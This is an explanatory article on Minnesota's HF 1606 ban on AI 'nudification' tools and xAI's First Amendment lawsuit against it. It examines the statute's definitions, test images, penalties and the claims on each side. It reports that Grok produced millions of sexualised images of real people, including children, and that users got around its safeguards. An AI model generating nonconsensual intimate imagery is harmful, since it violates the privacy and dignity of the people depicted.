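# The free-speech and child-safety debate over Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification"

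## The law, the lawsuit and the two sides

HF 1606 is a Minnesota law that forbids the owners of websites, apps and software to let people "nudify" pictures. Under the law, this means altering or generating a realistic image of an identifiable person so that it shows an intimate part of the body that the original did not show. The law took effect on 1 August 2026 and was the first of its kind in the United States. Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block it, arguing that it violates free speech. On 2 October, a federal appeals court halted enforcement while the company appeals. The libertarian magazine Reason and the technology blog Techdirt said the law was broad enough to cover parodies and edited selfies. Its defenders, including Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, and Prince Harry and Meghan, said it would deprive predators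 of a tool.

The user of a nudification app uploads an ordinary photograph of someone in clothes, often from a social media page, and an image model returns a picture or video in which that person appears naked or in a sexual scene. The model keeps the person's real face and generates the body. The apps require no technical expertise, and children use them too, as The 19th's *Minnesota passes the nation's first ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) pointed out.

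Grok brought nudification to wide attention in the winter of 2025–26, when users of Musk's social network X used its new image-editing feature to alter photographs of real people. They produced about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, by one estimate in IBTimes UK's *Who is Drew Roach?* (2026). Governments around the world protested, and in January xAI announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing (Levy and Ortutay, *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech*, 2026).

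### How the ban passed

In June 2024 Molly Kelley learned that a family friend had made pornographic images of her from her social media photos, and that she was one of about 80 women he had targeted. Kelley and two other victims then backed a Minnesota bill to ban AI nudification, according to MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban*. Rep. Jess Hanson and Sen. Erin Maye Quade, both members of the Democratic–Farmer–Labor Party (the state's Democrats), sponsored it.

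The House passed the bill 132–1 on 23 April 2026, the Senate passed it 65–0 on 29 April, and Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May. The only real partisan dispute on the House floor was over a Republican amendment to require age checks on pornography sites, which failed along party lines after Hanson objected that it would muddy the bill.

HF 1606 targets whoever owns or controls a nudification tool. Earlier state and federal laws on sexual deepfakes (fake images or videos that pass for real ones) mostly penalise the person who makes or spreads the picture, though the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 also requires websites to set up a process for removing it. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* created no new crime, but it lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can also sue for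 up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages.

Rep. Drew Roach, a first-term Republican from Farmington, cast the only vote against the bill. He called the material "disgusting" and "vile" and agreed that victims deserve justice, but thought the bill missed the root of the problem. According to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Ban on nudification technology passes House by wide margin*, he complained in the floor debate that the bill would "attack a software, a manufacturer" when the state should pursue the perpetrators "with the full force of the law". He added that a skilled person could still nudify a photo unaided. Hanson replied that making the image is the root cause, and that the state does pursue perpetrators but existing law is too weak to catch many of them.

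Roach's stated objection was about who should be held responsible for the images, not about free speech. The lopsided vote is good evidence of how legislators saw the harm but poor evidence of whether the law is constitutional, an issue that became prominent only when xAI sued.

### The lawsuit so far

The plaintiff in the court papers is X.AI LLC, and most coverage of the case still calls the company xAI, but it has changed owners and names since the Grok episode. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 in a merger that valued the combined firm at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The AI business renamed itself SpaceXAI in July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). On 4 October, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" in place of AI,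 Musk said the business would become SpaceXSI but gave no date for the change, according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026).

Most of the dates for the main steps below come from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

- **27 July 2026:** xAI sued Ellison, whose office enforces the ban, in federal court in Minnesota. Two days later it asked for an emergency order.
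- **31 July:** Judge Donovan Frank refused the emergency request.
- **1 August:** The law took effect.
- **4 September:** Frank refused a preliminary injunction, and xAI gave notice of appeal the same day.
- **9 September:** Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, reported that Frank had also declined to suspend the law during the appeal.
- **2 October:** The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, granted xAI the injunction that Frank had refused and put the law on hold, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported.

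All of these rulings concern what happens while the case is pending. A temporary restraining order briefly blocks enforcement in an emergency. A preliminary injunction blocks it until the trial court decides the lawsuit, and an injunction pending appeal blocks it while a higher court reviews a ruling. A judge considering a preliminary injunction weighs the challenger's chance of winning, the irreparable harm the challenger would otherwise suffer, the harm an injunction would do to others, and the public interest. A law can therefore survive such a motion and later be struck down, or be blocked at first and later upheld. Frank did not decide the First Amendment question, and the Eighth Circuit gave no reasons in its one-sentence order.

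### What each side claims

xAI's case is that Minnesota aimed at one kind of image and hit a great many others. The company objects that the legal definition of an intimate part takes in areas of the body that people routinely show in public, and that the ban applies even if the person in the picture agreed to the edit or made it. It also complains of liability for images that its own rules forbid, since the law has no "safe harbor", meaning no protection for a firm that tries in good faith to prevent misuse. TechSpot relayed the company's arithmetic: 100,000 images at $500,000 each would come to $50 billion. That figure is a ceiling, because the statute caps the penalty and does not fix it, but a company deciding whether to keep a feature running has to reckon with the ceiling. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users, who would then lose satire, restored family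 photographs and other lawful work along with the abuse. It argues that existing laws already deal with the harmful conduct, and it has begun to sue users who, it alleges, got around Grok's safeguards.

Ellison and the sponsors answer that those laws apply too late. Someone must first find the picture, and then a platform has to take it down or prosecutors have to identify and reach the culprit. More than half of victims do not know who the culprit is, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Regulating the tool, they argue, prevents the image from being made. The state argues that the ban regulates a product feature, which xAI admits it can switch off, and leaves people free to express what they like by other means. The office also denies that satire is at risk, because the ban covers only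 images realistic enough to fool a reasonable person and exempts software that requires real human skill. Hanson made the moral argument in MPR News' *Elon Musk's company X.AI sues Minnesota over new law* (2026), saying that companies disclaim what people choose to do, "but at the same time, you're providing the tool ..."

### Where they agree

Neither side in the case defends making nude images of real people without their consent. xAI does not contest the state's interest in banning the spread of such AI-generated images, and its complaint grants that Minnesota "likely has a compelling interest" in preventing people from creating them as well as distributing them. Its terms of service prohibit nudification, and it says it suspends offenders and reports suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). State and federal law already ban CSAM, which means sexually explicit images of minors. Critics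 of the law also condemn the apps, as Roach did when voting against it.

The two sides agree less about images that a user makes but never shares. xAI argued in its motion that the state's interest is different when a user only creates an image than when the user also shares it. The Attorney General's Office replied that Grok has already disseminated the image by delivering it to the person who requested it, and that the injury to dignity and privacy happens at that moment. If the wrong lies in distribution, rules against distribution look like the natural remedy and a ban on the tool looks excessive, but those rules would apply too late if the wrong lies in making the image.

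### The legal ideas in plain words

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids federal and state governments from abridging freedom of speech, which includes pictures, films and tasteless jokes. A few categories are not protected, including legally obscene material and sexual images of real children. The amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so xAI does not contradict itself by banning nudification on its own service while denying that Minnesota may impose this particular ban by law.

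A **content-based law** applies to expression because of what it depicts or communicates. For example, a ban on loudspeaker speeches about taxes is content-based, while a ban on all loudspeaker use after 10 p.m. is content-neutral. xAI argues that Minnesota's ban is content-based because whether an image is unlawful depends on what it depicts. Minnesota argues that the ban is content-neutral because it regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone is saying.

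Whether a law is content-based or content-neutral usually determines how closely a court examines it. Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and narrowly tailored means. Courts take "narrowly tailored" to mean the least restrictive means that would work, and a milder alternative counts against the law only if it would be at least as effective. Few laws pass, though the Supreme Court has said that some do. A content-neutral law that burdens speech faces intermediate scrutiny, an easier test that requires a substantial state interest and a burden on speech not substantially greater than necessary. Minnesota says its ban would pass either test. xAI largely concedes the state's interest, so the dispute under both tests is mostly about whether the ban is tailored narrowly enough.

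Under the **overbreadth** doctrine, a court can strike down a law that restricts a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate reach. A few sympathetic examples are therefore not enough for xAI if the law mostly covers unprotected material, and the Attorney General's Office faults the company for offering no figures on how much lawful imagery is at stake. The doctrine also lets a challenger rely on the rights of people who are not in court. This helps xAI, whose argument relies heavily on what its users want to make, but the state disputes that the company can assert the rights of users whose conduct its own rules prohibit.

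**Strict liability** applies regardless of what the defendant knew or intended, or how careful it was. A driver with a faulty speedometer, for example, can still get a speeding ticket. xAI says the ban works this way, so a company could owe penalties for an image that slipped past filters it had built in good faith. It says fear of those penalties will push companies to block lawful edits as well. The state answers that xAI plainly knows how to identify and count the unlawful uses of Grok and has not stopped them. That answer has some force against xAI, but less against a smaller developer with a cleaner record, which the law also covers.

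### Four questions for judging the dispute

The first disagreement is over what the ban covers. xAI says the law covers an image of a shirtless politician, while Ellison's office says it exempts parody and satire altogether. They cannot both be right, and the statutory definitions are short enough to test against actual examples.

The next questions are how many of these images exist, how many show children, and how much of the harm comes from tools like Grok. A reader also needs those answers to judge overbreadth, because they make up one side of the comparison.

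Whether the Constitution allows the ban depends on those two matters and on whether a rule about software is a rule about speech at all, a question that counting images can't settle.

The last question is whether a narrower law would work as well. Minnesota's legislators could have made an exception for consent, or held companies liable only if they acted knowingly. Texas did roughly that in 2025. Its law makes the owner of a site or app liable for a nudified image if the owner knew that the person depicted had not consented, or failed to remove the image promptly when told about it. If a law like that would protect people as well as Minnesota's does, HF 1606 may well fail strict scrutiny, and its supporters would lose little by rewriting it. But xAI's strongest argument is much weaker if the narrower law would let most of the images through.

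## Would the ban reach parodies and edited selfies?

The ban very probably applies when an AI service turns someone's clothed selfie into a swimsuit picture, even if that person asked for the edit. Parodies are harder to classify. The law has no exception for satire, so an AI service may make a satirical picture only if it doesn't meet one of the ban's conditions, usually because it doesn't look real enough. The Eighth Circuit's order of 2 October has suspended enforcement, but xAI's appeal depends heavily on how far the law's definitions extend.

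### What the law prohibits

The ban is a single section of Minnesota's commerce statutes. It applies to any company or individual that owns or controls a "website, application, software, program, or other service". They must not allow users to access, download or use the service to nudify an image or video, and they must not nudify one for a user. The second prohibition closely fits a chatbot like Grok, because the company's own model makes the picture when a user requests it.

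The ban covers apps built for undressing people and also general-purpose software, such as an ordinary image editor, that can produce a nudified picture on request. In *The Absurdity of a "Right" to Nudify Children*, Ellison (2026) described the product at issue as a tool whose "primary purpose" is stripping real people of their clothes, but the statute contains no such condition.

A picture counts as nudified only if it shows an intimate part that did not appear in "an original unaltered image or video" of the person and is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to the person depicted. The first condition excludes unaltered photographs. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office pointed out that the ban does not cover a photograph of someone who went topless in public, because nobody has added anything to it.

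The wording is less clear about pictures made from scratch. If someone types "the governor at the beach" instead of uploading a photo, there is no original to compare with the result, and the text doesn't specify whether any existing photograph of the governor could serve as one. It probably could, since the definition includes images that a service has "generated" as well as those it has altered.

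The person must also be identifiable, either from the image or from personal information displayed with it. It is enough for one person to recognise them, even if that is the person pictured. An image without a face could therefore qualify if its subject recognised their own tattoo. Images of wholly invented people do not qualify.

The legislature took its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's criminal sexual conduct laws: the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks or breast of a human being. The list makes sense in laws against unwanted touching but fits pictures less well, because people show their inner thighs at any swimming pool and "breast" is not limited to women. The definition also does not require nudity. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office accepts this, and told the federal court that the ban applies when a photo of a fully clothed person is edited to show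 them in a speedo. If the term remains unclear, the office wants the court to refer the question to the Minnesota Supreme Court.

The ban exempts tools that require technical skill, which the statute defines as a "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" by a human who directs, shapes or controls the output. *Act Summary* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a plain-language summary for legislators, likewise ties the exception to what the website, app or software requires. A user's own talent therefore does not matter. Even if an artist spent an afternoon refining requests to Grok, Grok would not be exempt, because the next user could get a similar picture with one sentence.

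A separate clause forbids anyone, not only owners, from advertising or promoting a nudification service, so an advertising network or a paid influencer could violate it.

The attorney general can seek civil penalties, and the person in the picture can sue. A court can triple that person's actual damages, including those for mental anguish, and the service may also have to pay their legal fees. Someone who proved $20,000 in actual damages could receive up to $60,000 before any punitive damages and fees. Minnesota courts can hear the case if either party lives in the state, so a Minnesotan can sue an app company based elsewhere. The civil penalties go to the state rather than directly to the person in the picture, and the state must spend them on grants for organisations that help crime victims.

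### What the law leaves out

The ban applies regardless of consent, and it treats an image kept on the user's phone the same as one posted to a pornography site. It has no exceptions for satire, journalism, art or medicine, and the same rules cover images of a child and images of a president.

The text also does not require that the owner know about the image or intend anyone to make it. A company with good filters might argue that it did not "allow" an edit that a determined user obtained by tricking its software. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office did not offer that reading when it answered xAI's complaint about strict liability. The argument also would not help much if the company's own model made the picture, because the prohibition on nudifying images for users does not include the word "allow".

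Minnesota has included such conditions in earlier laws. Its 2023 statute on election deepfakes applies to a person who disseminates a deepfake without the depicted person's consent and knows, or reasonably should know, that it is a deepfake, according to the text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). HF 1606 has none of those three limits.

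The two laws differ partly because they have different targets. The election law makes individuals criminally liable for what they spread, while HF 1606 makes businesses civilly liable for what their tools can do. An app cannot easily check whether the woman in an uploaded photo has agreed to the edit, and a rule that applied only once an image was shared would not prevent the image from being made. Those are reasons to leave out consent and distribution, but they do not explain why the law has no exception for medical or journalistic uses.

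### The objection in Reason

Elizabeth Nolan Brown, who writes about sex and technology for Reason, focused on these omissions in an article on 5 August. She thinks the law should target people who use nudification services to strip someone without consent and then share the pictures, whether to harass or embarrass that person or to pretend that the person had undressed for them. Neither consent nor sharing has any role in HF 1606.

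According to Brown, the law covers satirical, journalistic and artistic images, and even a picture of a shirtless man or someone's inner thigh. It also bars a service from digitally undressing a user who asks for it or another consenting adult, and from showing the user in a bikini. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, gives two examples of images the law would cover: a *South Park* video of a naked Donald Trump in a desert, and a picture Trump posted of a swim in the Lincoln Memorial reflecting pool.

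Brown also relayed Masnick's point that HF 1606 is not limited to images of minors and is not a law about CSAM, which was already illegal. Brown objected that a company's good-faith efforts to stop abuse would not protect it from penalties, and therefore concluded that xAI "should win" its First Amendment case.

Brown is right about selfies and consenting adults, as the state largely confirms in its own court papers, but other parts of the article overstate the law. Brown wrote that it covers using software to create images of anyone "in a less than fully-clothed state", but bare shoulders and stomachs are not intimate parts. Brown also described the realism condition too loosely, as covering a picture that a reasonable person "might not know" was fake. The statute requires that a reasonable person *would* believe the body part was real, and many parodies could fool an inattentive viewer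 without meeting that condition.

### Nine test images

Suppose that someone typed a request into an AI service and received each picture below within seconds, except for the *South Park* video and the manual edit. All the examples show an identifiable person.

| Picture | New intimate part? | Realistic enough? | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed classmate made nude | Yes | Yes | Yes |
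| Child put in a bikini | Yes, on the state's view of swimwear | Yes | Very probably |
| Adult who consents to a nude edit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Own selfie edited into a swimsuit | Yes, on the state's view of swimwear | Yes | Very probably |
| Trump in the reflecting pool | Only if a man's chest is a "breast" | Disputed | Doubtful; the state says no |
| Sumo picture in xAI's complaint | Yes | Disputed | Doubtful |
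| *South Park* video of Trump | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Obvious cartoon | Possibly | No | No |
| Manual Photoshop edit | Yes | Yes | No, because the tool requires skill |

The ban applies most clearly when a student uses an app to turn a photo of a clothed classmate into a nude image. The original photo showed no intimate part, the result looks real, and the app took no skill to use. The app's owner is liable even if the student lied about having permission. The student is not liable under HF 1606, though other laws may apply, especially if the classmate is a minor.

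Under the reading the state applied to speedos, the ban would cover an edited image of a child in an ordinary bikini, because it shows the inner thigh and part of the breast. Masnick opposes the law but condemned Grok for putting people, including children, in bathing suits. Brown and Masnick are correct that CSAM is already illegal, but CSAM laws cover sexually explicit images, and a plain swimsuit picture may not qualify. Their argument therefore does not fully address the concerns of a parent who finds such a picture of their daughter.

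The same words determine whether the ban covers the swimsuit selfie. The body parts are the same, the picture looks equally real, and neither age nor consent makes a difference. A more modest swimsuit might escape the ban, depending on its cut. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says the law protects people from the display of intimate parts that they "did not themselves choose to present to the world". Someone who edits their own selfie has made that choice, so the rule applies to a case that the state's reason for it doesn't cover.

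The ban applies even more clearly to nude images of consenting adults, because the law has no exception for consent. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office does not dispute this. It argues that adults who want a nude photo of themselves can take one, and that the law bars only the use of a harmful technology to get the same result. Read literally, the statute would even let the consenting person sue the service afterwards, though someone who wanted the picture would have trouble proving damages.

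#### The political pictures

It is unclear whether Trump's reflecting-pool picture shows an "intimate part" or is realistic enough to be covered. The body part most likely to count as intimate is a bare male chest. The phrase "breast of a human being" favours xAI's reading, but few people would call a man's chest a breast, and a court might follow ordinary usage. The chest may look convincingly like Trump's, but it is implausible that he and Vice President JD Vance would swim together at the Lincoln Memorial. The statutory wording concerns belief about the body part, which suggests that an absurd setting does not exempt a realistic body. A court could still decide that a reasonable person would judge the picture as a whole.

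The state favours the second approach. In July, the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) described the ban as one that "implicitly exempts parody and satire". Two weeks later, the office argued that the exemption was complete. It reasoned that an image must be believable to count as nudified, whereas the Supreme Court has described parody as something nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts. The office therefore told the court that xAI was wrong to think the ban would reach its pictures of politicians in the reflecting pool and in a boxing ring, but it did not specify which of the ban's conditions the pictures failed to meet.

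That argument works for a parody that nobody would believe. It is weaker for satire that looks like a photograph and relies on context for the joke. A caption or "parody" label can supply that context when someone posts the picture, but the service has to decide whether to make the image before anyone has written one.

The state's answer to another of xAI's examples, turning a male politician into a shirtless strongman, adds to the doubt. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office called this satire "perfectly acceptable" as long as its creator avoids automatic tools. It suggested Photoshop, whose results it thought people could more easily identify as fake. If the law fully exempted satire, the creator would have no reason to avoid Grok. The two statements are consistent only if "satire" means satire that looks fake.

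A favourable interpretation from the attorney general would also give companies limited reassurance. The federal court must consider it, as the office noted, but the person in a picture can sue without the attorney general. For example, a Minnesota politician who disliked a shirtless caricature could ask a judge to read the statute differently.

The sumo picture raises less doubt about body parts, because a wrestler's belt leaves the buttocks and inner thighs bare. The outcome depends on how the artist or software drew the body. If a famously thin man appears with a wrestler's bulk, a reasonable person would not believe the body was his, so the state's parody argument would probably exclude the picture from the ban. If he appears with his usual build, the picture starts to resemble the speedo example, which the state says is unlawful, and the parody argument might not exclude it.

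Brown and Masnick picked a weak example in the *South Park* video. Techdirt's *Oh My God, TAKE IT DOWN Kills Parody* noted that a viewer might have taken the walking Trump for real footage until he began to strip, when the use of AI became apparent. The video also gives Trump's genitals eyes and a voice. Professionals made it, so the exception for tools that require skill may also apply. The ban would probably apply to a Grok user who requested a plain, lifelike video of Trump walking naked through a desert, even if the political message were identical.

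#### Cartoons and manual edits

The ban does not cover an obvious cartoon, even a nude or insulting one, because it does not meet the realism condition. This leaves satirists a good deal of room for visual ridicule. They can, for example, use an AI service to draw a politician nude in the style of a newspaper caricature.

Manual Photoshop edits are outside the ban for a different reason, which is that the software requires substantial skill from its user. This is true even if the result is flawless and the subject is a classmate who did not consent. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office gave photoshopping as an example of what remains lawful under HF 1606. But Photoshop now also includes AI features that alter a picture in response to a typed instruction. If one of these produced a nudified image, Adobe, which owns Photoshop, could not rely on the difficulty of the manual tools.

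### What the penalty could cost

The statute's $500,000 maximum applies to each unlawful access, download or use. If each image counts as one use, the largest possible penalties are:

- **One image:** $500,000
- **Ten images:** $5 million
- **1,000 images:** $500 million

The statute sets no minimum penalty, so a court could impose $1,000 for each of the 1,000 images, or $1 million in total. FOX 9's *Nudification becomes illegal for websites, apps in Minnesota on Aug. 1* wrongly gave $500,000 as the minimum that someone could sue for over each violation. It also confused the penalty with damages. Only the attorney general can seek the $500,000 penalty, while the person in the picture sues for damages based on actual losses. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) correctly described the figure as the maximum that the attorney general can seek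 from a technology company.

The assumption of one use per image could be wrong in either direction. A single request to an image generator may return four pictures, which could count as one use or four. Someone who downloads an app, opens it and uses it to undress someone in one photo has arguably completed a download, an access and a use. The statute does not explain how to count them. If each counts separately, that one photo would expose the app's owner to $1.5 million.

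### Who pays, and who loses a tool

Someone who asks Grok for a swimsuit selfie faces no fine or lawsuit under HF 1606. Ellison wrote before the law took effect that the penalty falls on the platform, not on individual users. The headline on Brown's article in Reason said the ban "could punish people" over parodies and selfies, but the line beneath it more accurately referred to punishing services.

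Local news reports made a similar mistake. FOX 9 reported in *Minnesota sued over nudification law by Elon Musk-led AI company* that the law made it illegal to use AI to create nude images of someone without consent. This misstates who is liable and the role of consent. A separate bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), did target users. It was posted the day after Governor Walz signed the ban and would have made it a crime to nudify an image of another person. Its sponsors would have had less need for it if HF 1606 already punished users.

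Some individuals could still owe penalties. A lone programmer who runs a nudification website owns a service, and anyone who promotes that website violates the advertising clause. A hobbyist who runs an open image model on a home computer is a harder case because the software's owner is also its only user. The prohibitions refer to allowing "a user" to do something or acting "on behalf of a user", which suggests that the owner and the user are different people, so the ban probably doesn't cover the hobbyist.

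For most people, the drawback is losing a tool, such as the Grok features that xAI said it would suspend in Minnesota. eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* warned that the same product's capabilities and restrictions could increasingly vary by state, and that other image generators could face the same problem.

The ban's effect on users depends on how companies respond as well as on the law itself. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says that colouring pages and restored family photographs are plainly lawful, and the law's definitions support this. But xAI's prediction that companies will block lawful edits is plausible, because a company loses very little by refusing a harmless edit and risks a large penalty by allowing a nudified image. Political pictures of doubtful legality are likely to be among the first edits companies block.

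The state replied that users can make the same picture in other ways. It compared them to a teacher who wants to show part of a DVD in class. In a copyright case, a federal appeals court reasoned that the teacher did not need to break the disc's encryption, because the teacher could play the DVD and fast-forward to that part.

The comparison works well for an adult who wants a nude photo and owns a camera. It works less well for a shopper who wants to preview a swimsuit before buying it, or a patient who wants to preview the result of breast reconstruction, since neither can photograph something that does not exist yet. Satirists who can draw or use Photoshop can still do so, but those who can't lose the tool that substituted for those skills. The legislature removed it deliberately. Molly Kelley, the victim who campaigned for the bill, told legislators that a 12-year-old could photograph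 a classmate and make a pornographic deepfake while walking between classes.

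## What Harry and Meghan and the law's other defenders argued

The law's defenders argued that nobody should be able to use an app to make a fake nude image of another person, and that the state must act before the image exists because punishing the person who made it comes too late. This is a strong argument for regulating the tools, but a weaker one for the parts of HF 1606 that critics dislike, such as the lack of an exception for consent. Most defenders did not discuss those parts. Attorney General Keith Ellison's office was the main one that did, because it had to answer xAI in court.

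### Harry and Meghan's statement

Prince Harry and Meghan defended the law in *Can we all agree technology should not enable predators to target children?* (2026), published on their website by the Office of Prince Harry and Meghan. They dated it August but must have written it on 31 July, because they said the law would take effect "tomorrow". They argued that nudification apps harm women and children, that Minnesota's politicians agreed to stop them, that technology companies resist such laws to protect their profits, and that children should not suffer during the resulting delay.

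The question in their title is easy to answer, because everyone in the dispute, including xAI, agrees that technology should not enable predators to target children. The two sides disagree about what else the law would stop.

The couple wrote that the apps let people generate nude images of others, sometimes children, without their consent. They cited figures on how many deepfakes are pornographic and how many depict women. This harm is a good reason to pass some law. But the couple described only victims who had not consented, so their argument gives no reason to stop an AI service from editing a photo for an adult who wants a nude or swimsuit picture of herself.

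The couple then cited the vote as proof of consensus. They correctly reported that the state Senate passed the bill 65–0, but also said it was "unanimously agreed" that the technology would protect predators and hurt innocent people. Rep. Drew Roach voted against the bill in the House, and *Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) gives the full tally as 197 to 1. The mistake is small, since Roach also condemned the images. The couple were right that the support was bipartisan, and *Elon Musk's AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification ban* (Griffith, 2026) describes the legislature as evenly divided. But legislators vote on a whole bill, and the same 197 might have passed a version with an exception for consenting adults, so the tally is weak evidence that the ban needed to be this broad.

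The couple also wrote that leaders in Pennsylvania, North Dakota and California had "followed Minnesota" by proposing measures and opening investigations. That order looks wrong for California, at least. Its attorney general was already investigating xAI in mid-January, according to The Express Tribune's *Global pressure forces X to restrict Grok over sexualised deepfake images* (2026), more than three months before Minnesota's legislature passed the ban.

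#### The company's motive

In their statement, Harry and Meghan accused the technology industry of fighting these bills "to protect their bottom line" and xAI of limiting its financial risk instead of responding to evidence of abuse. They said a British lawmaker, an Arkansas family and five children from Tennessee had sued over Grok "just this week."

Only one of those lawsuits, the second Arkansas case, began in the week of the couple's statement, and the others were older. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026), filed on 31 July, gives the dates. The five children filed an amended complaint on 7 July, so their case had begun earlier. Two Arkansas families sued on 23 and 29 July, and a newspaper had reported the lawmaker's suit on 3 June. The state's lawyers listed the same three groups under the heading "recent lawsuits", which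 may explain the error.

The Tennessee case may also be a poor example of what Grok does. KUOW reported on what appears to be the same class action when it had three plaintiffs, who alleged that the culprit had used an unnamed app running on xAI's technology, not Grok itself.

Even with the right dates, a financial motive would not show that xAI is wrong about the law. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, no admirer of Musk, made much the same objections. The profit motive is a better argument for penalties. If companies respond mainly to profit, a law that costs them money may persuade them to build better filters. A law that penalised only companies that knew about the images, or ignored complaints, would also put pressure on their profits.

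#### The cost of waiting

The statement ends with the questions of whether AI can improve the world while it enables "the worst in humans", and whether children should "pay the price while we wait to find out". The second question mattered in practice on 31 July, because xAI was asking a judge to stop the law from taking effect the next day. The state argued in court that people would make more nudified images with each day of delay, and that xAI's financial interests should not outweigh the privacy of Minnesotans.

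This is a fair point about who bears the risk. xAI can recover lost revenue more easily than a teenager can recover her privacy. The ban has been on hold since 2 October, and potential victims are the ones waiting. But the couple left out other people the law would burden, such as satirists who cannot draw. They also did not consider whether a narrower law could protect children just as soon, perhaps with less risk that a court would block it.

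### What TechRadar's columnist added

Eric Hal Schwartz endorsed the couple's position on 6 August in a TechRadar column, *Minnesota showed why Harry and Meghan are right about Grok*. Schwartz quoted their statement as beginning, "Technology should not enable predators to target children." On the couple's website, those words appear only as part of the question in the title, and the text starts with the Senate vote. Schwartz may have used a different version, because the next sentence Schwartz quoted is not there either. It begins with "Yet" and discusses xAI's lawsuit, which makes the company seem to reject the principle. The question on the website leaves more room for xAI to agree.

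Schwartz argued that a feature remains Grok's responsibility no matter who types the prompt, and that protecting victims has to begin before anyone creates a deepfake. This is a good answer to Roach's complaint that the bill attacked a manufacturer for what its customers do. xAI's model produces the naked body itself, so the company is more like a print shop that fills an order than a camera maker, which has no part in the photographs people take.

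But a company can be responsible for a feature without owing a penalty for every failure. The law could hold xAI responsible for its product by requiring it to build good filters, fix known gaps and act on complaints. Minnesota went further by giving companies no defence for good-faith efforts. Schwartz left the law's constitutionality to the courts, so the column is a moral case for regulating Grok more than a defence of this statute.

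### Ellison's case for a product rule

In an essay published on 29 July, two days after xAI sued him, Ellison wrote that the law "doesn't ban ideas, opinions, or political speech" but regulates commercial products. He called it consumer protection and accused xAI of "manufacturing abuse at scale". On this view, the ban resembles a safety rule for a household appliance. The state prohibits a product from doing something dangerous and penalizes the company that supplies it if it does.

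Ellison's comparison helps explain why the law imposes strict liability and ignores consent, two features that critics dislike. American courts already hold manufacturers liable for some defective products regardless of how careful they were, so strict liability is less unusual for a product than for a publisher. Product rules also often ignore consent. A shop can't sell a banned toy even to a parent who accepts the risk. But an appliance doesn't produce pictures, so the comparison works only if a court can treat an image generator as a product without also treating the ban as a restriction on expression.

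Ellison also argued that the speech at stake isn't xAI's, because it uses "someone else's body and face". The right to speak, he wrote, does not include a right to "weaponize another person's likeness for sexual degradation". This argument is persuasive when a man undresses a colleague in a photo, but it does not apply to a woman who edits a picture of herself, because the body and face are her own. Using someone's likeness also can't be enough to justify a ban, because cartoonists routinely depict politicians without permission. Ellison's argument therefore has to rest mostly on the sexual degradation, which a shirtless caricature may not involve.

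He praised the legislature for drawing a "narrow line", but his description made the law sound narrower than it is. He wrote that it prohibits "commercial" nudification services, but the statute also covers a free website run by a hobbyist. He was right that images of invented people and software that requires human skill fall outside the ban. His claim that the law exempts "general AI art" is true only if the art does not realistically show an identifiable person's intimate parts. The essay's passage about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein has no bearing on whether the ban is a good law.

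In his title, Ellison accused xAI of claiming a "right" to nudify children, which the company has not claimed. In *Elon Musk's Grok sues Minnesota for right to keep 'nudifying' images*, published by Baptist News Global in October, Olds (2026) similarly accused xAI of defending its right to produce nonconsensual images, but conceded that this was "not exactly" how xAI would put it. Both writers treated the worst use of the tool as what xAI wants to protect. This makes the lawsuit easier to condemn, but they do not answer its actual complaint.

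### The sponsors and the victims

Rep. Jess Hanson, the bill's House sponsor, responded on 28 July in *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota House of Representatives, 2026). She called nudification "an indefensible tool of AI" that school bullies use to humiliate classmates and stalkers and abusers use to intimidate people. She blamed it, without giving a source, for a 26,000% surge in child sexual abuse material and predicted that physical violence against children would follow. She said she looked forward to hearing Musk explain nudification's "redeeming qualities".

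That challenge relies on the everyday meaning of nudification, which is undressing someone in a picture, usually without permission. Few people would defend that. But under HF 1606, a service can also "nudify" a consenting adult by putting them in a swimsuit, and a tool that lets shoppers preview swimsuits has obvious redeeming qualities. Much of the public argument was confused because the defenders and xAI used the same word for different sets of images.

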